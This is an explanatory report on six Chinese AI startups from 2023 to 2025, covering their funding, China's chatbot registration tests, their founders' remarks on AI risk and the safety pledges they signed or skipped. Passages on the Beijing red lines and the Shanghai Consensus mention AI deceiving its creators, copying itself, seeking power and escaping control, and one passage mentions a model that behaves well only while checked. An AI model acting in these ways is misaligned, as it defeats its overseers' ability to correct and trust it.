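# China's six "AI tiger" startups and their positions on AI safety, 2023 to 2025

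## The six companies and the rules they worked under

The "AI tigers" are six Chinese startups that build large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They are Zhipu AI (Z.ai abroad since 2025), Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Baichuan, 01.AI and StepFun. They raised more money than any other young Chinese companies in the rush that followed ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and investors hoped that one of them would become China's OpenAI. The group does not include DeepSeek, the Hangzhou lab whose cheap models upset the market in early 2025. The tigers' founders spoke in public about the dangers of advanced AI, and several of the companies signed safety pledges, but the companies' actions often matched neither the statements nor the pledges. A constant need for money and one binding set of government rules shaped their conduct from the start.

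The local nickname "AI tigers" at first covered four companies, Baichuan, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, in contrast to four older "AI dragons" such as the image-recognition company SenseTime (Jiang, *China's four new AI tigers*, 2024). StepFun and 01.AI had joined the list by the time TechNode published *Meet China's top six AI unicorns* (2025), when each of the six was worth more than $1 billion. The business magazine Caixin put them on its cover the same week, with the story in Chinese (Liu, *The Emergence of the Six Little Tigers*) and in English (Liu and Han, *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI*, 2025).

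| Company | Founder or head | Founded | First main product | Main investors | Valuation, end of 2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | Zhang Peng (chief executive), Tang Jie (chief scientist) | June 2019 | Own language model, August 2022 | Alibaba, Tencent, Ant, Meituan, state funds | Over 20bn yuan ($2.7bn) | Liu and Han; TechNode |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | December 2021 | Glow, an app for chatting with AI characters, October 2022 | Alibaba | About $3bn | Liu; TechNode |
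| Baichuan | Wang Xiaochuan, Ru Liyun | March 2023 | Baichuan-7B model, mid-2023 | Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, state funds | 20bn yuan ($2.7bn) | Liu and Han; TechNode |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin | March 2023 | Kimi chatbot, late 2023 | Alibaba, Xiaohongshu | $3bn | TechNode |
| 01.AI | Kai-Fu Lee | March 2023 | Yi language models | Alibaba Cloud, Southeast Asian investors | Over $1bn | Liu and Han; TechNode |
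| StepFun | Jiang Daxin | April 2023 | Language and image models, public from March 2024 | Venture funds; backing from former Microsoft executive Shen Xiangyang | Over $1bn | Liu; TechNode |

The dates and valuations are approximate. TechNode reports that Lee started 01.AI in July 2023 rather than March. Baichuan had opened a new funding round at a valuation of 20 billion yuan but had not closed one at that valuation.

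### What the money bought

Yang Zhilin's account of starting Moonshot shows how quickly he had to move. Yang, born in 1992, had studied at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon and interned at Google. He spent a month or two in the United States around New Year 2023, looking for people to work with. One night there he estimated the cost of a serious attempt, based on the computation needed to train a model and then run it for the likely number of users. He concluded that he would need at least $100 million within a few months. A year later, he recalled that he had told few people because nobody would have thought it possible.

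He also believed he had only about a month to raise it. In January 2023 investors had not yet recognized the importance of ChatGPT, and by April, he thought, he would have had almost no chance. His first round brought in less than $100 million, but the two rounds of 2023 together raised nearly 2 billion yuan (about $270 million). In February 2024 Alibaba led a third round of more than $1 billion. The investors valued Moonshot at $1.5 billion before the investment, or about $2.5 billion after it, which made the 80-person company the most valuable Chinese language-model startup at that point. The figures for the 2024 deal come from press reports, as Moonshot declined to comment.

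Most of that money went on computing. The largest expense is pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from very large amounts of text. An industry source told Liu and Han that a company had to retrain its main model every three months to stay competitive, at around 300 million yuan each time. At that price, the money Moonshot took in during 2023 would have covered six runs, with little left for salaries. Lin (2026), in *After tech giants, a new cohort of “AI tigers” finds footing*, puts Zhipu's 2024 revenue at 312 million yuan, enough for one run. Yang said that matching GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, cost only tens of millions of dollars, and that he was raising money for the next two generations.

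Even with money, the startups struggled to get chips. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the US government restricted exports of the most powerful chips for training language models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). Yang said the price of a machine could jump by about 30% overnight and then fall back. According to Liu and Han, the top Chinese startups trained on thousands of chips, while OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI were building clusters of 100,000. The startups responded by using chips sparingly. Lee said that 01.AI had trained its Yi-Lightning model on 2,000 chips in a month and a half. Jiang Daxin of StepFun said scarcity also limited what his company could attempt. OpenAI could try several technical routes at once, while StepFun waited to see which one worked and then aimed to catch up within six months.

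The tigers also competed with China's large internet companies. Kimi was an early leader among Chinese chatbots until May 2024, when ByteDance launched a rival, Doubao, and advertised it through Douyin, its short-video app. By September Doubao had 42 million monthly users and was the biggest AI app in China. ByteDance also priced the underlying model 99% below the going rate, and Alibaba and Tencent cut their own prices in response. These competitors were often the tigers' shareholders and suppliers as well. Meinhardt and colleagues list Alibaba and Tencent among Moonshot's backers. MiniMax's later prospectus, which Lin cites, shows that Alibaba owned an eighth of the shares and made $54.9 million in sales to MiniMax over nine months.

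A startup that didn't own a popular app like Douyin had one cheap way to find users, which was to release a model with open weights. This meant publishing the model's learned parameters so that anyone could download, run and alter it. Baichuan did so within 100 days of its founding. Some of the founders did not think this was wise, at least at first.

A company in this position has little to spare for safety research that no customer or regulator asks for. The regulator's requirements are written down, but it is hard to tell from outside how much of this research each of the six did anyway. *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of 2024 by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, covers companies' pledges and public statements instead of their internal practices, because the companies disclosed so little about those practices.

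### Registering a chatbot

In July 2023, seven central government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (the national internet regulator), issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August. The measures apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video, whether through an app or a programming interface. They exempt companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. Under these rules, a startup could therefore train a model of any capability and study it indefinitely without telling anyone. None of the 24 articles deals with publishing a model's weights.

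Article 17 holds the main duty. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must go through an assessment and a filing with the regulator before it opens. "Filing" sounds like posting a form, but Concordia AI compares the process to a licensing regime, and the steps bear that out. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets them out in this order:

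1. The company notifies the cyberspace office of its province and collects the filing form.
2. It gathers the paperwork, which includes details of the training data, the user agreement, the rules for its data labellers, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It tests the model itself, writes an assessment report and sets up test accounts.
4. It hands all this to the provincial office. Some of the accounts run with the company's extra content filter and some without, so officials can look at the bare model too.
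5. Provincial officials read the papers and test the model. If they are not satisfied, the company changes the papers or the model and tries again. If they are, they pass the case up to Beijing.
6. The national regulator reviews the papers and the technology a second time. It then issues a filing number or sends the company back to the beginning.

An app that merely calls somebody else's filed model has an easier time. It registers too, but without an assessment report.

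In step 3 the company writes its own test, within limits set by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) recommends a bank of at least 2,000 questions spread over 31 listed risks, with new questions every month. The company checks the model's answers by hand, by keyword and with a classifier (a program that sorts acceptable text from unacceptable). For each check it draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

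A second test covers refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse every political question. Three people then sign the report, including the company's legal representative.

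The rules had real consequences for the companies. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a July 2024 *Financial Times* article that named Moonshot and 01.AI among the companies the regulator had forced into a review of their models. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* reports that many of the officials' questions concerned sensitive political topics and President Xi Jinping, and that an employee of one Hangzhou company described months of trial and error. MiniMax had run into regulatory trouble earlier with Glow, an app that drew 5 million users in its first four months. Liu reports that MiniMax released a similar app, Xingye, only after obtaining licences in August 2023. The Measures let officials suspend a service in serious cases, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the regulator may take down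 public services that have not filed.

Cui (2025) reported in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* that the regulator had counted 64 filed services by December 2023 and 188 by August 2024. The total was 302 at the end of 2024, and Concordia AI counts 238 of those as filed that year. Another 446 followed in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245, along with 955 apps that run on other companies' filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

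### What the tests covered

Eight of the 31 risks concern what TC260 calls violations of core socialist values, including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, harm to the country's image, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets, and seven concern individual rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, matter mainly for services in areas such as medicine.

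Frontier risks are severe harms from the most capable AI models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. TC260 covers them in only part of one paragraph, where it tells companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. That paragraph comes with no question bank or pass rate. The tested categories overlap somewhat with these risks, since a question about bomb-making could presumably fall under terrorism. But although a filing number is decent evidence that a chatbot avoids forbidden political topics, it is very weak evidence about whether the chatbot would help someone make a pathogen.

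TC260 went further in September 2024, when it published a governance framework that discusses biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control. In January 2025 it published a draft list of future standards that included loss of control. But Concordia AI notes that the framework is not a formal standard. The draft list only proposed standards, so it did not yet give the six companies anything to comply with.

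### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". Specialists writing in English tend to use "safety" for harm from a system's own behaviour or from accidents, and "security" for protection against attackers or threats to the state. Chinese readers infer the meaning from context, but translators into English have to choose between the two words.

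English translations of the registration rules render the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) as both "security" and "safety". Article 17 of the central government's Measures requires "security assessments" in the English translation, while the translated TC260 document requires the same companies to carry out "safety assessments" for the same filing. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau, writing in Chinese, uses one term throughout, *anquan pinggu* (安全评估). Official translations also vary. When the Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight of AI *anquan* at its July 2024 meeting, the official English version used "safety", where some earlier documents had used "security". Concordia AI noted the change, but also reports that the meeting placed the issue under both national security and public safety, alongside cybersecurity and natural disasters.

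The same ambiguity affects founders' statements and the commitments companies sign. A promise of *anquan* testing could refer to the 2,000 questions of the registration exam, a check on whether hackers can get at user data, or a test of whether the model would help build a weapon, and English readers see only the word the translator chose. The hazards listed beside the promise are a better guide to its meaning. Subversion, discrimination and leaked personal data suggest work the law already required, while weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control would mean the company was promising something the registration process did not test.

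## What the founders said about risk and openness

By that measure, only a few of the founders' public remarks clearly concern frontier risks. Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed a statement listing five such risks in March 2024, and Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot each named one that June. All three did so at gatherings of AI researchers. Most of what they said was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

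### Yang Zhilin in February 2024

Yang gave two long interviews that month. The first appeared on 21 February in Overseas Unicorn, a Chinese publication on technology startups and investment, and ChinaTalk published a translation titled *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. The interviewers noted that Anthropic, the American lab behind Claude, emphasized interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer. When they asked for his view, Yang said interpretability was "fundamentally about trust". If a model never made things up, he said, nobody would need an explanation, because everything it said would be correct.

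That deals with only one kind of failure, because a model can get its facts right and still pursue an aim nobody intended. Correct answers won't reveal that aim, so researchers who worry about loss of control want to examine the model's internal workings. Yang's idea of trust seems closer to that of a consumer business. Later in the interview, he measured an AI product's long-term value by how much personal information people would put into it, which they would do only if they trusted it. He added that a company shouldn't build features just to collect that information.

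Yang took a similar view of alignment, treating it as a problem of finding enough of the right data. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) defines alignment as controlling what AI systems tend to do and making their actions beneficial to society. Models improve in a fairly regular way as developers add computing power and data, a pattern known as a scaling law, and Yang said alignment had a scaling law too. The data for alignment, such as records of which answers people prefer, cost much more than the text used in pretraining. He hoped models would eventually generate this data themselves and cut the cost by several orders of magnitude.

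This is a coherent engineering view, and it may well be right about made-up facts. But it relies on people being able to recognize good behaviour. The hard case for safety is a model that behaves well only while somebody is checking, and more examples of approved behaviour don't obviously fix that.

The interviewers also asked Yang whether he had thought about AGI's ultimate effect on society, given that building it might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Yang said the one fairly certain effect was higher productivity. He said a piece of software in 2024 contained the fixed intelligence of 1,000 programmers, while a future one might contain that of a million people and improve every day. He also said that training on many languages together would affect culture and values and that fewer people might work for money, but he didn't mention any way AGI could go badly.

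In the second interview, published on 29 February, Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News gave Yang three more direct chances to discuss risk. She first asked about Geoffrey Hinton, the deep learning pioneer who had been warning about AI. Yang said Hinton's concern showed great confidence in how capable the technology would become, but he did not say whether he thought Hinton was right about the danger.

Zhang then asked what Yang would do to protect humanity if he ran the world's leading AI company. Yang replied, "Thinking about this now is lacking some preconditions," but said Moonshot was willing to work with others in society and put more safety measures in its models. Finally, Zhang asked what he would least like to see from AGI. Yang said he was rather optimistic and expected it to help civilization reach its next stage.

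His answer about preconditions is hard to reconcile with his forecasts. In the same interview he expected "some degree of AGI" within three years and put the chance that scaling would fail at about zero. Those forecasts leave only until early 2027 to work out how to protect people. He also promised more safety measures without naming a hazard, so it is unclear what he meant.

Yang volunteered one goal that bears directly on frontier risks. He told Overseas Unicorn that today's AI has a power cable and a data cable, and that the next generation has to unplug the data cable, meaning that models would keep improving without new data from people. He presented this as the answer to a shortage of text. He told Tencent that it was one of Moonshot's next two milestones, two to three years away at most. Less than two weeks later, Zhang Peng signed a statement that listed autonomous self-improvement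 among the things AI systems must never do.

The two positions can be reconciled, since a model can learn from text it wrote itself while engineers still decide when to train it and whether to release it. But Yang did not mention any such check when he described the goal.

### Yang on open and closed models

Just after Google released the weights of its Gemma model, Zhang Xiaojun asked Yang whether a startup could use open models. Yang said that open models were behind closed ones and that the gap didn't look temporary. He argued that anyone used to be able to contribute to an open-source project, but the development of open language models was still centralized, and many outside contributions had never been tested with serious computing power. He said talent and capital would gather around the closed models, so those would end up better.

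He concluded from this that if he had a leading model, releasing it openly would most likely be unreasonable as a business decision. Companies that were behind might do it, he said, or a company might release a small model to disrupt the market, since it would lose little by giving the model away. He had also told Overseas Unicorn that the users of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights, were too scattered for its makers to learn from them, so it could improve only when the underlying model did.

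Yang expressed a different view in a podcast with the investor Cao Xi, recorded over a year before AI Proem's newsletter summarized it in *Moonshot AI's Founder* (2025). He worried that if people pursued AGI in the wrong way, a few of them would control it and the risks would rise. He thought open source would spread that control, and that personalized, open models could prevent a dystopia.

He may have distinguished between what was good for the world and what was sensible for the leading company, or he may have changed his mind between the two conversations. The discrepancy may also come from AI Proem, which paraphrased this passage instead of quoting it. It published the paraphrase shortly after Moonshot released its Kimi K2 model with open weights in July 2025, when it would have been easy to read the new policy into the old conversation. The Tencent transcript, which gives both questions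 and answers, is probably better evidence of what he thought in early 2024.

Yang's case against openness was commercial and his case for it was about who holds power, so neither dealt with misuse. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone with some skill can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the company can't recall it.

### The June 2024 panel

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, held its annual conference over two days in mid-June 2024. Synced (2024) reported that more than 200 scholars and industry experts took part, including speakers from OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind. Some of the founders already had ties to the academy. Jiang (2024) notes that several of its researchers on Wudao, an early Chinese language model project, had gone on to lead startups. ChinaTalk lists Yang among Wudao's technical contributors.

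Concordia AI, the employer of Zhou, Ng and Tse, had already co-hosted a full-day forum on safety and alignment at the 2023 conference.

Four chief executives gave their views on AI safety at the 2024 event. According to Concordia AI, Wang compared AGI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction. Yang raised the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions". Zhang said Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments, an international safety pledge from the month before. The head of the startup ModelBest talked about the risks of putting models into robots and in the hands of end users.

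Wang's comparison was the bluntest statement from any of the six, but what it implies depends on which part of the analogy he meant. Nuclear bombs kill people when someone decides to use them, and governments have tried to manage that danger by controlling materials and signing treaties. Yang's remark was about a different danger, that a system could cause harm no person chose. Treaties might help with that too, but someone would also have to work out how to detect and correct a model's intentions, which is roughly the research Yang had been relaxed about in February.

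The analogy also raises an awkward question about openness, because publishing bomb designs would be dangerous, yet Baichuan had published the weights of its first model. Wang could reasonably reply that a small model from 2023 was nowhere near AGI. He would then need a capability threshold above which Baichuan would stop publishing weights, and the comparison with nuclear bombs doesn't provide one.

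The remark was a real change from Yang's answers in February, when he had said that the preconditions for thinking about how to protect humanity were missing. He was now naming one of the main ways people might lose control of AI, though he did not indicate in the remark how likely he thought it was.

### Zhang Peng and the Beijing red lines

Zhang had put his name to something more specific three months earlier. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that began near Oxford in October 2023. The second took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. It ended with a statement that set out five red lines for AI, which Zhou, Ng and Tse list:

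- autonomous replication or improvement, where a system copies or upgrades itself
- power seeking
- helping to develop weapons, in particular weapons of mass destruction
- cyberattacks
- deception, including of the system's own creators

Every item on the list is a frontier risk, and the registration test barely covered any of them. The signatories also wanted developers to register models above a certain capability level, and companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and governance. They presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second day.

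Retraining every three months would cost a competitive company 1.2 billion yuan a year, by the industry estimate. A third of that is 400 million yuan, more than Zhipu's revenue for 2024. The statement Zhang signed was a set of recommendations, so it did not oblige Zhipu to spend any of this. But he endorsed a demand that would have been very expensive for his own company if enforced, which makes his signature harder to dismiss than a remark on a panel.

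Zhipu's published work at the time was much narrower. Zhou, Ng and Tse examined its paper on training the ChatGLM models with human feedback, a method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to guide further training. The paper's definition of safety covered harmful, toxic and controversial content. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, had said he was working on "superalignment", which he described as making sure AI shares human values and can reflect on itself. Zhipu had published no research on it as of May 2024.

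Tang signed the next statement from the Dialogues in Venice in September 2024. Its signatories called AI safety a global public good and asked for international agreements on emergencies, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and research on how to verify developers' claims. Two of Zhipu's leaders had now endorsed detailed statements on frontier risks within six months, which none of the other five companies matched.

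### Kai-Fu Lee, Yan Junjie and Jiang Daxin

Zhou, Ng and Tse report that Lee, Zhang Ya-Qin (a former president of Baidu) and Zhang Hongjiang (the Beijing academy's founding chairman) wanted companies to reserve a minimum share of their staff or money for AI safety. The shares they proposed ranged from 10% to 20%, well below the third that the Dialogues' signatories had asked for. On the same budget of 1.2 billion yuan, that comes to between 120 and 240 million yuan a year.

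The effect of such a minimum depends on what a company may count towards it. Ant Group, the payments company, claimed in December 2023 that nearly 20% of the technical staff on its large-model team worked on ethics, but outsiders could not check this. If writing test questions and blocking keywords count as safety work, a company can use much of its 10% for work the regulator already requires. Lee's figure also doesn't show which risks he considered most serious, or whether he thought extinction was one of them.

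Yan Junjie of MiniMax and Jiang Daxin of StepFun left far less on record about risk and openness. Zhou, Ng and Tse quote neither man in their survey of spring 2024, nor does Concordia AI in its review of the whole year. This is only weak evidence that they didn't care. Both ran companies in Shanghai, while the March meeting and the June conference were in Beijing, so the difference may partly reflect who attended.

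### Real concern or the right words for the audience

Yang emphasized different things to different audiences. He talked about productivity to an investment publication, expressed optimism to a reporter, and spoke to AI researchers about models with their own intentions. This variation would be expected if the founders were mostly telling each audience what it wanted to hear.

A milder explanation is that he answered the questions he was asked, and talked about safety when that was the topic. This fits the Overseas Unicorn interview, where the question about society was very broad, but not the Tencent interview, where the reporter asked explicitly about Hinton's warnings and the protection of humanity.

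He might also have become more worried between February and June, though his next remarks don't support that much. At a November 2024 press event for k0-math, a mathematical reasoning model, someone asked Yang about competition with ByteDance's Doubao. He said that whoever achieved AGI, it would be "a great outcome". This was partly politeness towards a rival, and it would be unfair to infer too much from it. But a person seriously worried about models with their own intentions would presumably care who built the first AGI and how carefully they did it.

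The main evidence on the other side is the podcast with the investor Cao Xi, where Yang brought up a danger even though he was talking to an investor. He also recommended openness while telling the press that a leading company shouldn't practise it, so he wasn't simply advertising Moonshot's strategy. However, the danger he described was a few people controlling AI, and he apparently didn't mention AI escaping everyone's control.

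By the time Wang mentioned nuclear bombs, a founder in China could talk about extinction without getting into political trouble, and might even have gained some credit for it. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had lectured President Xi Jinping and other leaders on AI in 2018, wrote articles in late 2023 for newspapers under the Central Party School and the party's publicity department. Zhou, Ng and Tse note that he warned in them of AGI leading to the "extinction of humanity". Concordia AI reports that Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024 that human control over AI was a red line.

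The remarks may still be sincere, since people can believe what is convenient to say. The evidence of concern would be stronger if a founder had raised frontier risks unprompted before an unreceptive audience, or gave something up as a result. Zhang comes closest, since the document he signed contained specific demands that applied to companies like his. Wang made a far more dramatic claim but attached no demand that Baichuan could have failed to meet.

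## The safety pledges: who signed and what followed

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, at a summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed initially, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Zhipu, the only one from China. This was the pledge Zhang Peng mentioned at the June 2024 panel. It included demands that Zhipu could fail to meet, one of which had a deadline.

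### What Zhipu promised at Seoul

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. A safety framework is a company's account of which model capabilities it would treat as dangerous and what it would do about them. The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), asks a company to:

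- assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples
- explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds, and what it will do if a model crosses one
- assign people and resources to this work, and report on it publicly

If a company can't bring the risk below a threshold, it must not develop or deploy the model at all. A company could have to give up a product to comply. The clause presumably covers open weights too, since publishing them is one way to deploy a model.

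The text lets companies choose their own thresholds, and nobody enforces them. It refers to "severe risks" without listing any, so outsiders can't tell which dangers a company has promised to control until it publishes its framework. The text applies only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company that trailed OpenAI could argue that none of its models qualified, though that would be a poor reason never to write a framework.

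Two more tigers joined three days before the deadline. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that it added organisations on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025) identified them as MiniMax, 01.AI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Magic, a Californian startup. This brought the total to 20, and all three Chinese signatories were tigers. 01.AI was already pulling back from pretraining by then, so it might never build the kind of model whose risks it had promised to control. The deadline was so close that it would be harsh to blame MiniMax or 01.AI for missing it, but that excuses a delay of months at most.

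### The Chinese pledge

MiniMax and 01.AI had already signed a domestic pledge alongside Zhipu. On 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), 17 companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists signatories by their registered names, so MiniMax appears as Shanghai Xiyu and 01.AI as Beijing Zero One Everything. Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and DeepSeek also signed.

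There are six commitments:

1. The company puts someone in charge of safety and sets up a specialist team. It sets its own risk baselines, takes "appropriate" safety measures when it releases something as open source, and manages risk from development through to deployment.
2. It has experts attack each model to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming, before releasing or updating it. For large models the tests focus on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
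3. It guards its training data against poisoning, where someone plants false or harmful examples. It also encrypts operational data and restricts access to business secrets and users' private information.
4. It monitors the hardware and software its AI runs on, stages practice break-ins and prepares a plan for security incidents.
5. It discloses its safety measures and tells the public what its models can do, where they fall short and what risks they carry.
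6. It researches the risks of new applications, such as robots and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), and shares the findings. The text mentions bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements".

Most of this concerns leaked data, hacked servers and unreliable answers. There is no mention of weapons or AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the only reference to loss of control is the phrase "uncontrollable elements", as a subject for research. A company could keep the second commitment by checking that its model gives sound medical advice, without testing whether the model would help someone design a virus.

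Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, compared the two pledges shortly before the Paris summit in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). He found similar promises on red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation, sometimes in identical words, and concluded that the Seoul pledge had probably inspired the Chinese text directly. The AIIA commitments go further on data and infrastructure security. They also include the line on open source, which matters more in China because so many of its leading models have open weights.

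The commitments set no thresholds at which a company would withhold a model. The "baselines" in the first commitment come closest. AGORA's English version calls them "realistic", while the Chinese wording (reproduced in Secrss, 2025) is closer to "baselines that fit actual needs". Under either wording, the company decides what it needs, and no clause requires it to withhold a model that falls short. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that its crackdown on technology companies was over. This seems plausible, but it is an outsider's inference.

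### The three companies that signed neither pledge

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Signed the AIIA commitments | Safety framework promised at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | May 2024 | December 2024 | None as of June 2026 |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | December 2024 | None as of October 2025 |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | December 2024 | None as of October 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | Not promised |
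| Baichuan | No | No | Not promised |
| StepFun | No | No | Not promised |

Moonshot, Baichuan and StepFun didn't join the AIIA commitments later either. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists five new signatories as of July 2025, bringing the total to 22: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company ZTE, and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, works with AIIA and tests models. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) gave the same total in January 2026 and still counted 20 Seoul signatories as of September 2025.

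Wang Xiaochuan and Yang Zhilin had both spoken of extreme risks, but neither man's company signed any of the pledges, and neither appears to have given a reason. Singer reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, but doesn't say which ones, and warns against reading the absences as a lack of interest. The two companies' absence from the AIIA list is more puzzling, because that pledge required less and phone makers were still joining it seven months after its launch.

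In July 2025, StepFun co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the Shanghai Consensus, a statement from the fourth International Dialogue on AI Safety. It warns that future AI systems may deceive people and escape their control, and it asks developers for safety assurances. Like Zhang's signature in Beijing the year before, Zhu's doesn't bind his company.

### What the signatories disclosed

CAICT asked signatories of the AIIA commitments to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used to evaluate models. Concordia AI reports that CAICT also encouraged them to describe how they evaluate risks, and referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had already promised a document of this kind under the Seoul commitments, so they could have used the same one for both pledges.

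The results came out in July. CAICT says 18 companies disclosed a total of 43 practices, covering team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency plans. It doesn't name the companies, so it is unclear whether any of the three tigers took part. Concordia AI reviewed the entries on the disclosure website and found them brief and generic, with little about what individual companies did. Outsiders could not use them to check whether a company such as Zhipu had red-teamed a particular model.

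On 26 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several partners released a revised version of the commitments, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. It keeps the first five commitments and adds a seventh on international cooperation. Under the revised sixth commitment, companies should assess how people might abuse AI and prevent such abuse in "high-risk scenarios", which the framework does not specify. The revision also deleted the reference to "uncontrollable elements", which was the text's only mention of control.

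*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) called this a "second round of commitments" and pointed out that DeepSeek was missing from it. A reader commented below the article that this was highly misleading. The reader said that the new text was a plan for future work that no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the first pledge.

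CAICT's announcement, which Secrss reposted, describes the framework as an initiative by members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of universities, laboratories and think tanks. It lists no company signatories, so DeepSeek's absence isn't evidence that it had backed out. The term "work plan" understates the framework, which consists of seven promises presented as a code of conduct. But without company signatories, the new promise to prevent misuse may not bind any model developer. CAICT said it would work with the existing signatories to put the framework into practice through disclosure and testing, but Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had signed only the weaker 2024 text.

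### The missing safety frameworks

None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, published the framework they had promised at Seoul. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists 12 companies with published frameworks in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, all of them among the 17 signatories outside China. It puts the three Chinese companies among those without one, along with the French company Mistral and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments.

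The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Zhipu still had no published framework almost 16 months after the deadline. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of outside experts grade AI companies about twice a year. The index doesn't cover MiniMax or 01.AI.

Zhipu has consistently received poor safety grades from the Future of Life Institute. It failed in July 2025, according to the institute's *AI安全指数*. In December, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave it a D, with 1.12 points on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. By July 2026 its grade had fallen to a D-, with 0.88 points, though it still ranked fifth out of nine, ahead of xAI and Mistral. Anthropic ranked first with only a C+.

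The 2026 panel gave Zhipu Fs for risk assessment, governance and its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. Its best mark was a C- for current harms, which includes privacy and performance on safety benchmarks. The reviewers credited it with more transparency than its Chinese peers and some real preparation for incidents. But they thought its rating mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than any leadership of its own, and described leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity".

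Zhipu promised to publish the framework it is missing, so it has much less ground than DeepSeek, which never signed at Seoul, to object that the index rewards voluntary publication while a Chinese company answers first to its regulator. The objection does have some force for DeepSeek, and the Institute itself attached a caveat about the norms behind its scores in 2025.

Zhipu has been more willing than most companies to engage in other ways. In July 2025 it answered the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not (*Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement*, 2025). In October 2025 Zhang Peng signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence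 Statement* (2025) reports no signature from the leaders of the other seven companies it covers.

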